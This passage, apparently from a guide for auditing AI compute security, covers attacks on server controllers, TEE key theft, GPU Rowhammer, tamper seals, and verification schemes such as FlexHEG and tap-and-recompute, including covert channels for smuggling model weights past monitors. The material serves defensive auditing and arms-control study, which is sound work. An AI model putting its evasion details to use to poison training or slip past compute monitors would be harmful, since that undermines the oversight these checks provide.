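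Both published scenarios involve a finished model answering users. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes another example from Eclypsium's report, in which a subtle change biases a model towards writing insecure code. If weights were altered during training, later updates would keep changing them. The effect might fade or end up in every later checkpoint, and we can't tell which from these scenarios.

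### How easily attackers reach management controllers

Eclypsium's attack needs a way into a DPU or a BMC. Two investigations in 2026 suggest that BMCs are often easy to break into. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that researchers at Lava found 36,872 controllers that answered from the public internet. Of these, 24,650 gave out data derived from a password before the user had logged in. An attacker can test password guesses against this data on other machines, so the controller records no failed logins.

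The researchers judged that they could recover about a third of the captured hashes from public word lists or predictable factory formats. Supermicro, whose servers made up most of the sample, gives each machine a factory password of ten capital letters. The researchers estimated that eight GPUs could try all 26^10 (about 141 trillion) combinations in an hour. Trying every password of 16 capital letters would take the same GPUs about 35,000 years.

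Better passwords do not help against flaws that bypass the login. Kerner, in *Out of band, out of mind*, reports that HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, disclosed 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in controllers from eight vendors in August 2026. Some let an attacker with no credentials run code on the server itself. An attacker could already enter roughly 12 per cent of controllers on internal networks without cracking a password, and the new flaws raise that to about one in three. In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) announced critical login-bypass and privilege flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source controller firmware that Supermicro uses in its newest generation of servers.

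Moore's internal figures come from runZero's customers, so they may not be typical of AI laboratories. The average is also of little use for judging any one cluster, because operators tend to buy thousands of identical servers, and a flaw in one server's controller probably exists in all the others.

Supermicro introduced one of these flaws when it added a hard-coded password to stop controllers from leaking password hashes, because that password created a new way to bypass the login.

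The check on firmware updates can fail too. In September 2025 the firmware security company Binarly disclosed two flaws in how Supermicro's controllers verify updates. The update file specified which parts the signature check should cover, so an attacker with administrator access could make altered firmware pass as genuine. One flaw bypassed a fix Supermicro had released that January. An auditor who sees "signed firmware" in a threat model should therefore ask whether anyone has tried to install an altered image, and on which firmware version.

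Attackers already use flaws of this kind. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that in June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a login bypass in AMI's baseboard management controller (BMC) firmware to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. It was reportedly the first BMC flaw on the list.

### Stolen keys and rewritten fuses

TEE.fail, a 2025 attack on server memory, showed that an attacker can steal attestation keys. It worked against AMD's SEV-SNP, for which AMD had declared the attack out of scope, and against Intel's equivalent protection. The attack uses a device, built for less than $1,000, that records traffic between the processor and its DDR5 memory. It requires physical access and control of the server's operating system.

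The processor encrypts this traffic, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. By watching which values repeated, the researchers recovered secret keys, including keys that Intel's processors use for attestation. Anyone with an attestation key can sign a convincing report for a server with no protection. The researchers also showed that this undermines NVIDIA's confidential computing, which relies on the processor's attestation as well as the GPU's.

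A verifier can limit the damage from a stolen key by accepting only keys from a register of known machines, each with a recorded location. The thief can then impersonate only the machine whose key they stole. However, the verifier must learn of the theft before it can remove the key from the register, and it cannot learn this from a good forgery.

Values that a manufacturer fixes in a chip may also be less permanent than a threat model assumes. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes how a researcher called Kate briefly disturbed a chip's power supply as it started and wrote fuses that NVIDIA had locked. The card, a cryptocurrency-mining product, uses the same die as the A100 data-centre accelerator. Kate increased the card's usable memory from 8 GB to 80 GB.

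The article doesn't mention an identity key, and writing a fuse is different from reading a secret. But many start-up checks rely on settings in fuses, so an auditor should ask whether anyone has tried a similar attack on the chips in use. The result also matters to a regulator that counts chips by their advertised performance. Kate reports that GPT-6 Astra designed the circuit board for the attack, which suggests older estimates of the skill such attacks require may be too high.

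### Bit flips in GPU memory

Some attacks change a model without altering the firmware or opening the server. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that electrical charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some bits flip. In 2025, GPUHammer did this on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory. Eclypsium reports that the attack reduced a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to below 1 per cent.

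NVIDIA advised users to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair small errors. ECC reduces the GPU's performance by roughly 10 per cent, so operators have a reason to leave it off. Sims's *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* describes a more aggressive attack by researchers at UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech. In some cases it gave them full access to the memory of both the GPU and the main processor. ECC only slowed the attack, but the researchers said enabling the IOMMU can help.

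Sims notes that researchers had demonstrated the attack only on the RTX 3060 and the A6000, and that nobody had reported it in the wild. Accelerators for large training runs use high-bandwidth memory, so these results are weak evidence about a training cluster. They are better evidence about the access an attacker needs. The attacker must be able to run a program on the GPU but does not need physical access, so clusters that several customers share are the most exposed. A cluster that runs only its owner's approved code is harder to attack this way.

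### The SL5 draft and current accelerators

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is a useful benchmark because it specifies what an accelerator would have to do if the rest of the server were compromised. The table compares the standard's main requirements with what current products offer.

| SL5 draft requirement | Current position |
|---|---|
| A protected store for the accelerator's keys, which the server cannot read | NVIDIA's H100 has keys fused into the chip. The auditor needs evidence of how well they resist physical attack |
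| Secure boot, firmware signed by the manufacturer, and signed measurements | The H100 does this at start-up |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls itself | On NVIDIA's Blackwell, isolation and code verification depend on the main processor's TEE |
| Encryption of all traffic between accelerators | Support varies, so the auditor has to check the product and the configuration |
| A signature check on all code, and protection against harmful sequences of approved operations | Current products lack protection against harmful sequences |
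| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted | Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks |

The Blackwell entry connects the accelerator to TEE.fail. If an attacker defeats the TEE on the main processor, the accelerator's isolation may fail even though its own firmware is genuine and its signature is valid. Listing "CPU attestation" and "GPU attestation" as two layers of defence in a threat model would therefore count one dependency twice.

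Harmful sequences of operations, which Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks, are less familiar. Each operation has a valid signature and looks harmless, but a compromised server can order them so that together they leak data. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible defences. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that uses firmware to check the order of tasks and does not require trusting the main processor. The other is to allow only large, pre-combined programs that someone has verified, which avoids depending on the chip's vendor but complicates the developer's software.

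A developer cannot add most of these features after buying the chips. Thiergart and colleagues warn that accelerator security takes years to develop and that customers have to influence the design early. An auditor who finds a gap should record it as a limitation of that hardware generation, because changing the configuration will not close it.

Documents alone will not show whether isolation works. Gu (2026) lists the lack of public specifications as one of the main obstacles to understanding confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs, since NVIDIA publishes only high-level overviews. The SL5 draft would have the buyer test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the server cannot read isolated memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware.

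Requiring manufacturer-signed firmware brings back the problem of trusting the vendor. The manufacturer, or a state that can compel it, could sign a malicious version that every accelerator would accept. A state inspecting a rival's cluster would want to examine the firmware itself and add the hashes of the versions it has examined to its own list.

### Seals, enclosures and sensors

Commercial TEEs exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so the operator has to detect or prevent them. A seal is the cheapest option. It shows that someone opened a server if an inspector recorded the seal's unique pattern beforehand, the attacker cannot copy it, and somebody checks it again. With inspections every 90 days, an attacker who steals a key the day after one can forge reports for 89 days before anyone sees the broken seal.

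An enclosure that reacts to tampering shortens that period by erasing its keys when its sensors detect an intrusion. The SL5 draft mentions erasing sensitive data as a possible response. The sensors need power, so the auditor should ask what protects the enclosure during shipping and storage. A false alarm also erases the keys. If each of 10,000 enclosures has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year (invented numbers), the operator will lose about ten working devices a year and may stop investigating alarms properly.

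AMD's planned layer of sensors on the back of a chip addresses only optical and other attacks that go through the silicon. An auditor cannot count it as a tested countermeasure until samples arrive. It also might not detect a device on the memory connection, which lies outside the chip. Anyone planning to rely on it would have to show separately how they protect the memory modules, circuit board and cables.

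The SL5 draft calls for protection wherever confidential data is unencrypted, so the auditor can trace the weights from storage to the accelerator and back, mark each place where they are unencrypted, and check whether a seal, an enclosure or a sensor covers it. This will miss attacks like TEE.fail, which worked on encrypted traffic, so the auditor should also mark places where an attacker could observe encrypted data for long periods.

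### Accepting and re-inspecting servers

The procedure below combines the SL5 draft's sample tests with checks against the attacks in this section. Attestation is quick and harmless, so the verifier can run it on every server. For tests that try to break a device, the verifier needs only a sample, at least when looking for a design fault.

| When | Check | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery, every server | Seals and serial numbers match the supplier's record | Someone may have opened or replaced the server. Keep it off the network and inspect the inside |
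| Delivery, sample | X-ray and electrical tests match the supplier's design | The board has an unexpected or missing part. This may be an undocumented revision, so hold the batch until the supplier explains it |
| Delivery, every server | Each device signs a fresh nonce, and its certificate leads back to the manufacturer | The device may be faulty, misconfigured or counterfeit. Do not use it until the manufacturer confirms its identity |
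| Delivery and every start | Measurements match the accepted list | The firmware is unknown or outdated. If the supplier cannot identify the hash, treat the server as compromised and keep a copy of the firmware |
| Delivery and every update, sample | The device rejects unsigned or altered firmware | The signature check does not work, so earlier passes on the same model are weak evidence |
| Delivery, sample | The server cannot read the accelerator's isolated memory | Isolation is off or broken. If all samples fail, suspect the configuration or the design before an attacker |
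| Every start | Memory access protections and ECC are on | The server is open to known attacks. If the settings were on before, find out who changed them |
| Monthly and after network changes | Controllers are unreachable from ordinary networks and have no factory passwords or known flaws | The controller was exposed, which does not prove that anyone used it. Check how long, and search the logs |
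| At random during operation, sample | Seals are intact, and the inside matches photographs taken at delivery | Someone has altered the server. Treat its keys as stolen and remove them from the register |

runZero has released OOBscan, an open-source tool that looks for vulnerable controllers. A clean scan rules out only the flaws the tool recognises.

The random physical inspection is the weakest part of the procedure. Suppose inspectors open a random 2 per cent of the servers each month (an invented rate). If an attacker leaves recording devices in 20 servers for a year, the inspectors have about a 99 per cent chance of opening at least one of them. If the attacker needs only one server to steal a key, the chance is 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22 per cent, when the device stays in place for a year, and lower still when the attacker removes it after an hour. For attacks on keys, the operator therefore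 has to rely mainly on controlling who is alone with a server, including during repairs.

Some events, such as a repair, a newly published attack on the same hardware, or the return of a rented server, should trigger a full inspection regardless of schedule. Eclypsium's Cloudborne research in 2019 showed that malicious controller firmware could remain on a server when it passed from one customer to the next. Reinstalling the firmware through the controller is unreliable because a compromised controller can falsely report that the update succeeded. A technician should rewrite the memory chip directly or replace the board.

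If a server in a training cluster fails the measurement or tampering checks, the developer should treat checkpoints saved since the server's last clean inspection as suspect until someone has recomputed part of the run on other machines.

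## Verifying what a cluster computed

A verifier can also avoid trusting every chip in a cluster by recomputing part of a run on other machines. The prover records the cluster's computations and sends the verifier a hash of each record, which commits the prover to the record without revealing it. Later the verifier picks some records at random, and separate machines repeat those computations. A chip with a hardware Trojan may pass every check on its identity and firmware, but if the Trojan changes a result, repeating the computation will give a different one.

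Recomputation has two weaknesses. The prover may leave work out of the records, and results do not always match exactly even when the prover is honest. An auditor who finds recomputation listed as a countermeasure needs evidence on both.

### Four subgoals and six layers

Baker and colleagues study rules on large-scale work, by which they mean thousands of AI chips running for several months. They split verification into four subgoals, listed here with an invented breach of each:

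- Declared work happened as the prover described it. A developer breaches this by reporting a short training run that was really a long one.
- Declared work follows the rules. A developer breaches this by reporting a model truthfully and releasing it although it failed a required safety test.
- Declared work accounts for all the use of known data centres. An operator breaches this by fitting a forbidden run between declared jobs.
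- Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. A state breaches this by building a second cluster that it never reports.

A verifier could achieve all four and still enforce a useless rule. Proving that a model scored below some threshold on a test does not show that the threshold makes anyone safer, and Baker and colleagues leave that question to separate analysis.

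They propose six layers of verification, each of which could verify compliance without the others if states built it fully.

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Reveals the most about what the chips did | Depends on the chip's suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
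| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Operators can add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, for example, and trusted chips repeat part of the declared work | Operators can add them to existing chips | Probably needs a separate trusted cluster for the analysis |
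| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches confidentially | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence from people, computers and communications | A state may be able to do it alone | Other parties cannot easily check the findings |

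The sensors let a verifier check the prover's declared jobs against an estimate of the cluster's total work. As an invented example, suppose the power readings suggest that a cluster did 95 units of work in a day, but the declared jobs account for only 70. The prover then has to explain the other 25.

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which an auditor should test. Network taps and analog sensors may both send their data to a small cluster that the two sides secure together, so an attacker who compromises that cluster could defeat both layers. Whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on the same employees, so a state that frightens its staff into silence weakens both.

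Baker and colleagues drew on published work and 18 expert interviews, and found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified. But they expect attackers to be able to circumvent the layers on and around the chips until researchers make substantial progress. Only the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance soon.

### FlexHEG

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains that an ideal trusted third party would inspect everything and report only whether the owner had kept the rules, but that rival states are unlikely to agree on one. The paper's FlexHEG design would give that job to a "guarantee processor" sealed in an enclosure with the accelerator.

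In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider the most robust, all data and instructions that enter or leave the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor. The verifier does not have to trust the accelerator's internal workings. A single accelerator reveals little, because most of its work is ordinary matrix multiplication, so the guarantee processors have to combine their observations:

1. Before a job starts, the operator declares which accelerators will exchange data.
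2. Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of the approved accelerators' guarantee processors. It generates a random key for its own outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, only to them. Other accelerators cannot read the data.
3. During the job, the guarantee processors record what passes through them, for example to count the operations used in training.
4. Afterwards they sign a certificate, such as "this model took fewer than *X* operations to train". The verifier checks the signature but learns neither the exact number nor the model's design.

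A guarantee processor could also spot-check the accelerator. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerator has 192 units that do its arithmetic, so a processor with roughly 1/192 of its power could repeat the work of one. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the direct links between NVIDIA H100 accelerators would take about 3 per cent of each chip's computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its memory about 11 per cent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats how much performance would be lost by passing everything through the guarantee processor as an open engineering question.

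The enclosure has to detect tampering. Petrie and Aarne suggest embedding a mesh of conductors in its walls, because cutting through a wall would change the mesh's electrical properties. A battery would keep the sensors running if someone disconnected the power. After an alarm, the device could erase its keys or destroy the chip, for example by discharging large capacitors into it.

Accelerators are hard to seal against tampering because each can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and any opening that lets the heat out may also let a tool in. An enclosure around a whole rack is quicker to design than one around each chip, but an attacker who opens it reaches many accelerators at once, and the operator may have to open it whenever a part fails.

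Petrie and Aarne concede that state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. As with altered chips, a few broken enclosures would matter mainly if they gave the attacker usable signing keys.

Timing is also a problem. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that if manufacturers built it into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier work. Counting from the paper's publication in April 2025, that means late 2028 at the earliest. Replacing the network card that links each accelerator to the rest of the cluster would be quicker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published a year later, puts FlexHEG in the same "requires R&D" category as Petrie's off-switch.

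An auditor should add the firmware update process to the attack tree. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could block its accelerator unless the processor installs new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months. Whoever can sign that firmware can change the rules or stop the chips, so Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from several states.

FlexHEG also cannot detect misuse that depends on what someone does with a result. Searching a program for security flaws is the same computation whether the owner plans to repair or exploit them.

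### Could rival states trust one chip?

FlexHEG works between rival states only if both trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne think this is achievable because the processor can be small and much simpler than an accelerator, and its designers can publish everything without giving away trade secrets. Inspectors could compare scans of randomly chosen chips with the published design. Another option is to run the same instructions on processors from three manufacturers and act on the majority result, so that a Trojan in one processor could not change the result by itself. Petrie and Aarne note that this could also make sabotage easier, since one compromised processor might be enough to stop the accelerator.

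Petrie and colleagues expect trust to grow gradually. Companies would first use such devices to protect their own models, which would reveal flaws. If states later wanted an agreement, their experts would question every design decision and take sample chips apart. Petrie and colleagues accept that the first version would not be entirely trustworthy, and would supplement it with inspections, whistleblowers and espionage while an international body worked on a better one.

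In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on chips that two rival states both trust. He cites the dopant Trojans described earlier and adds that even a trustworthy processor depends on other chips, such as the complex signal processor that a network tap needs to turn light into bits. Securing the supply chain for such parts takes years, even for a state that wants to trust only its own devices.

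Cankaya's strongest evidence comes from nuclear arms control. A warhead inspection instrument has to confirm that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design, just as a guarantee processor has to confirm that a training run was legal without revealing the model. According to Cankaya, researchers have tried for three decades to build inspection electronics that both sides would trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. The warhead instrument described earlier avoids the problem by using parts large enough to inspect.

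Other nuclear experience is more encouraging. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that hardware for AI agreements should aim to reveal tampering, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods do, rather than make it impossible. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but think an attacker would struggle to open a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, a state's refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, so inspectors do not always have to find what the state is hiding.

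The two sides disagree mainly about how much verification should depend on the chip. A partly trusted chip is useful as one source of evidence among several, because a cheat would also have to evade the others. If the whole agreement depends on the chip, Cankaya's objection is hard to answer, because no published inspection method can rule out every Trojan in a chip. Designers could reduce this problem by making the guarantee processor with an older manufacturing process, which makes inspection by microscope more effective, as long as the processor could keep up with the accelerator's traffic.

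### One request, from capture to verdict

Cankaya's alternative builds on the data-centre monitoring device he designed with colleagues. Each side trusts only its own digital equipment. The parts both sides must trust are analog and simple enough to inspect, such as a splitter made of two strands of glass fused together.

1. Capture: The question arrives over a link with a network tap, and the model's answer leaves over the same link. The tap receives only a stream of bytes, mixed with file transfers and other customers' traffic. It hashes the stream in groups of packets without interpreting it.
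2. Commitment: The hashes travel to the verifier over a fibre, and a splitter gives the prover a copy. The prover's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back into light, which removes anything hidden in its physical properties or timing. The tap adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a message, so each side notes when the hashes arrive.
3. Storage: The prover recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the data and writes a manifest, a list that says which hashes belong to which question and answer.
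4. Challenge: Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to an isolated set of computers inside the prover's facility.
5. Recomputation: The prover supplies the data behind those hashes, the manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the work. One trusted computer from each side reassembles the question and answer, checks them against the hashes and has the computation repeated.
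6. Verdict: Each trusted computer checks whether the work broke a rule, for example by using a model that is not on an approved list. The two compare their verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. If all is well, the verifier learns only that the chosen hashes passed.

The trusted computers should be simple, so they would pass the heavy calculations to faster hardware that nobody has to trust. An auditor should check that this hardware never receives the prover's answer, because a compromised machine could return that answer without doing the calculation.

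A check can fail in three ways, which call for different responses:

- The data is missing or does not match its hash. The prover has failed the challenge outright.
- The repeated computation gives a different answer. The prover may have lied about the work or the settings, or something may have broken.
- The two trusted computers disagree. No result leaves, and both sides have to investigate.

Cankaya leaves the two sides to negotiate how faults are investigated. Treating every fault as cheating could wreck the agreement, and he cites the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning about acting on ambiguous technical evidence. The verifier's computer could also leak information one bit at a time through deliberate disagreements, so the two sides need to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

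The design moves the trust problem but doesn't remove it. Cankaya would treat any chip as untrusted unless the state relying on it made and assembled it at home. By that standard, a state without a chip industry would have no trusted device of its own to put in the room.

### What 3,200 challenges establish

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record. As in sampling chips, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the total, so a verifier can monitor a huge cluster with a modest amount of recomputation.

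A small percentage can still be a large number of records. If a cluster produces a billion records a day (an invented figure) and 0.1 per cent are false, that is a million false records. If a cheat needs only 1,000 false records, the same 3,200 challenges have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including one of them.

The 96 per cent also assumes that recomputation always exposes a false record. The next difficulty is that honest records can fail too.

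### Why honest machines give different answers

Computers round the numbers they calculate with, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Accelerators add millions of numbers in parallel, and different GPU models combine them in different orders. During training, each small difference feeds into the next step.

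One solution is to accept small differences. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) do this in *OVIG* for a customer who pays a provider to adapt an existing model. They first repeat the same training honestly on different GPUs and use the differences between the gradients to set a boundary. After the real run, a committee repeats randomly chosen stretches of it and rejects any whose gradients differ by more than the boundary.

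Su and colleagues tested the method on language, vision and diffusion models, using ten GPUs. The attacks included skipping part of the data, reusing old updates and calculating with less precision. In another attack, the attacker knew the boundary and tried to change the model's behaviour while staying inside it. No attack succeeded against the method, whereas three earlier methods each failed against this last attacker in at least one setting.

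The provider could save evidence once every 2,000 training steps instead of at every step, which reduced storage and transmission 1,996-fold on one language model. The whole scheme added 14.3 per cent to the computation.

The boundary rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest results when the training set-up stayed the same, and up to 1.1 per cent when Su and colleagues reused it for other set-ups. That is a small nuisance for a customer, but over the 3,200 challenges, a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent would produce about 16 alarms from a completely honest cluster. If 0.1 per cent of a cluster's records were false, they would add only about three real alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent, each check would have to wrongly reject fewer than about 1 in 60,000 honest records. These rates were measured on stretches of training, not network records, so they may not carry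 over, but an auditor should ask for the false-alarm rate alongside the detection rate.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, which also accepts small differences. It divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few steps. The provider hashes the data that passes between blocks, and the customer later chooses blocks for a TEE to recompute. AFTUNE lengthened training by 11 to 36 per cent on two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, depending on block size. Larger blocks add less time but let more rounding differences build up.

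Jin and colleagues found that the number format can determine whether a check is useful. When they checked a trained model's answers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many AI systems use, the rounding differences between honest computations were about as large as some of the changes an attacker would need to alter an answer, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. With the 32-bit format float32, the honest differences shrank by three to four orders of magnitude, and a threshold could separate them. In training, bfloat16 was good enough, because a harmful change to the weights had to be orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences.

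The chance of detection also depends on how widely the cheating spreads. If a provider skips a quarter of the training steps, checking 5 per cent of the blocks has an 87 per cent chance of detecting it. If the provider alters a tenth of the parameters at a single step, checking half of all the blocks has only a 50 per cent chance. Well-chosen checks do much better than random ones. When a tenth of the training data was poisoned, checking 20 per cent of all blocks had a 36 per cent chance of detecting it, but checking 10 per cent of the blocks where data enters the model had a 98 per cent chance.

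Neither system is ready for use between rival states. AFTUNE relies on a TEE, which has the weaknesses described earlier. Su and colleagues assume that most of the committee is honest and that providers respond to financial penalties. Their system does not keep the data private during a dispute. They also leave out attacks on the optimizer's saved state, the running totals that training uses to set the size of each update.

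The alternative to tolerance is exact repetition. Cankaya and colleagues report that a model's answers are identical bit for bit when the hardware, software and batch (the group of requests processed together) are the same. They would require the prover to log these details. The AI company DeepSeek has released software that makes answers repeatable whatever the batch, supposedly with little loss of speed. This evidence comes from finished models, and Su and colleagues consider exact repetition difficult to deploy in optimised training on mixed hardware. Mathematical proofs that a computation was correct would avoid repetition, but Jin and colleagues cite a system that needs up to 15 minutes for each word fragment produced by a model with 13 billion parameters.

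### Covert channels

The prover could hide a message in any difference that the verifier tolerates. This would create a covert channel, a hidden way to pass information through a link or device that someone is watching, which the prover could use to get the results of forbidden work past the tap. Cankaya and colleagues estimate what would remain after their device has removed the channels it can, assuming a constantly busy cluster of 200,000 GPUs. The third column converts their estimates into the time needed to smuggle out a one-terabyte model.

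| Channel | Estimated capacity | Time for one terabyte | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small choices in a model's answers | About 40 megabits a second | Under 3 days | Make answers exactly repeatable, or add noise to hide the choices |
| Number of packets in each time window | About 2 kilobits a second | About 130 years | Send a fixed number of packets in a fixed order |
| Pretended hardware failures | About 1 kilobit a day | Millions of years | Look for suspicious failure rates, or add false failures |

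The order in which packets from different connections leave could carry much more information than the number of packets, so the second remedy has to deal with both. Answers are by far the largest channel, so reproducing them exactly is important for security as well as accuracy.

Even the smallest channel matters if the result is short. One kilobit is about 20 words, enough to describe a weakness that a forbidden model running inside the cluster found in a rival's software. The tap does not prevent the computation, so Cankaya and colleagues recommend other checks as well, such as tapping the traffic between accelerators and tracking how busy the chips were.

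Their device does not cover concealed radio transmitters, messages hidden in users' questions, or signals sent through power lines or changes in heat. An attack tree that lists "covert channels" as one leaf with "network tap" beside it would hide all of these gaps.

### Undeclared clusters and installation

Taps and guarantee processors provide evidence only about the machines they are attached to. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computing from the scope of their device. Petrie and colleagues would address it by monitoring the factories that make AI chips and registering every powerful chip in an international database, though they expect these measures to miss some chips, including older stock and consumer GPUs. Baker and colleagues would also use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, supplemented by satellite images and public information.

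Someone also has to install the equipment correctly. A tap cannot detect traffic on a cable that bypasses it, and there are many chances to add such a cable while a building is under construction. Cankaya assumes that the site's perimeter, everyone who enters, and the cables to the taps are constantly monitored, and that the optical parts are occasionally inspected. He does not specify how to set up the system securely, and notes that a full design would have to protect every stage of the equipment's life. The threat model for a tap therefore needs its own branches for manufacture, shipping, installation and repair, as an accelerator's does.

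### The European testbed

Researchers have not yet shown that a complete system of this kind survives a determined attack. Cankaya and colleagues tested their device only in a software simulation. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to test a complete system on two servers with eight H100 accelerators each. A government-funded research institute will host the system in a working cluster, and the project is planned to last 18 months.

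Lucid Computing wants to verify where servers are, how their owner uses them and which model they have loaded. In each server, a replacement management module starts before the other components, checks the server's firmware and signs its power readings. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) attest the software and the model, and special network equipment restricts and measures traffic. Another computer inside the cluster compares this evidence with a signed list of jobs.

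The institute's red team will attack the system using methods including forged attestation, false power readings, substituted firmware, covert network routes and physical tampering. Lucid Computing will not see the test plan in advance, and both sides will agree before testing on how to publish the results, including failures. This arrangement is better than that in many of the studies described earlier, where the same people built a defence and chose the attacks.

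The system has to estimate computing work from power use with an error of at most 10 per cent, detect any unauthorised move of the GPUs and detect traffic above approved limits. Lucid Computing must also fix every serious vulnerability that the tests reveal. An error of 10 per cent is small for 16 accelerators. In a cluster of 100,000, if every estimate were 10 per cent too low, the work of 10,000 accelerators could go undetected, which is large-scale computing by Baker and colleagues' definition.

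Success would not validate the tap-and-recompute design either, because the first version records measurements of the traffic, not its contents. Lucid Computing also plans to develop prototypes for recomputation. It cites a review by the company Amodo, which found that work on securing recomputation servers and checking tap installation was not on track, and that nobody had begun red-teaming recomputation.

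Lucid Computing says the project is just starting and has invited suggestions for claims to test. It acknowledges that scaling from two servers to 100,000 accelerators is unsolved and that the system cannot detect undeclared computing. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

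## Writing the audit verdict

An auditor finishes the checks with findings of very different strength: proofs about a simplified model, tests on a sample of machines, and promises from suppliers. Whoever ordered the audit wants one statement. Developers often phrase such statements as a plain yes or no, but *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that the evidence often does not allow that. It is safer to write out the reasoning from the findings to the statement before choosing its wording.

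### Claims, evidence and doubts

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) describe the usual method of splitting a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. Beside the argument, they write a side-claim that the split leaves nothing out. In a threat model, "these are all the attacks" is a side-claim.

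Assurance 2.0, a recent version of the method, adds a way to record objections. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an electrician who claims that a new light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. A sceptic replies that any of these could work today and fail next week. Testing the bulb again does not answer this objection. The electrician has to change the claim, for instance to say that the light works now and will keep working for a stated time.

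Bloomfield and colleagues call such an objection a defeater. Until someone investigates it, the claim it attacks counts as "unsupported", which does not mean false, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top. If the investigation refutes the objection, the objection stays in the file as a comment. If the investigation confirms it, someone has to change the system or the case, or accept the problem as a residual risk and explain in writing why its likelihood and impact are tolerable. A case is closed when it has no gaps and no unresolved objections.

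Eliminative argumentation lists the reasons why a claim might be false and tries to rule out each one. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon in 1620, and Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein applied it to assurance cases in *Eliminative Induction*. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as the absence of doubt, so confidence grows as the auditor eliminates doubts. This method suits an attack tree, which already lists ways the claim could fail. But an auditor can't eliminate a doubt that nobody has raised, so the side-claim about completeness needs its own evidence.

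To weigh that evidence, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tree is either complete or missing one branch, and that reviewers notice a missing branch 60 per cent of the time and never report one that isn't missing. They will always approve a complete tree and will approve an incomplete one 40 per cent of the time, so their approval is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times as likely if the tree is complete. An auditor who was 50 per cent confident that the tree was complete should now be 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or 71 per cent, confident. If the reviewers notice a missing branch only 30 per cent of the time, the same approval should raise that confidence only to 59 per cent.

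### A short case with three doubts

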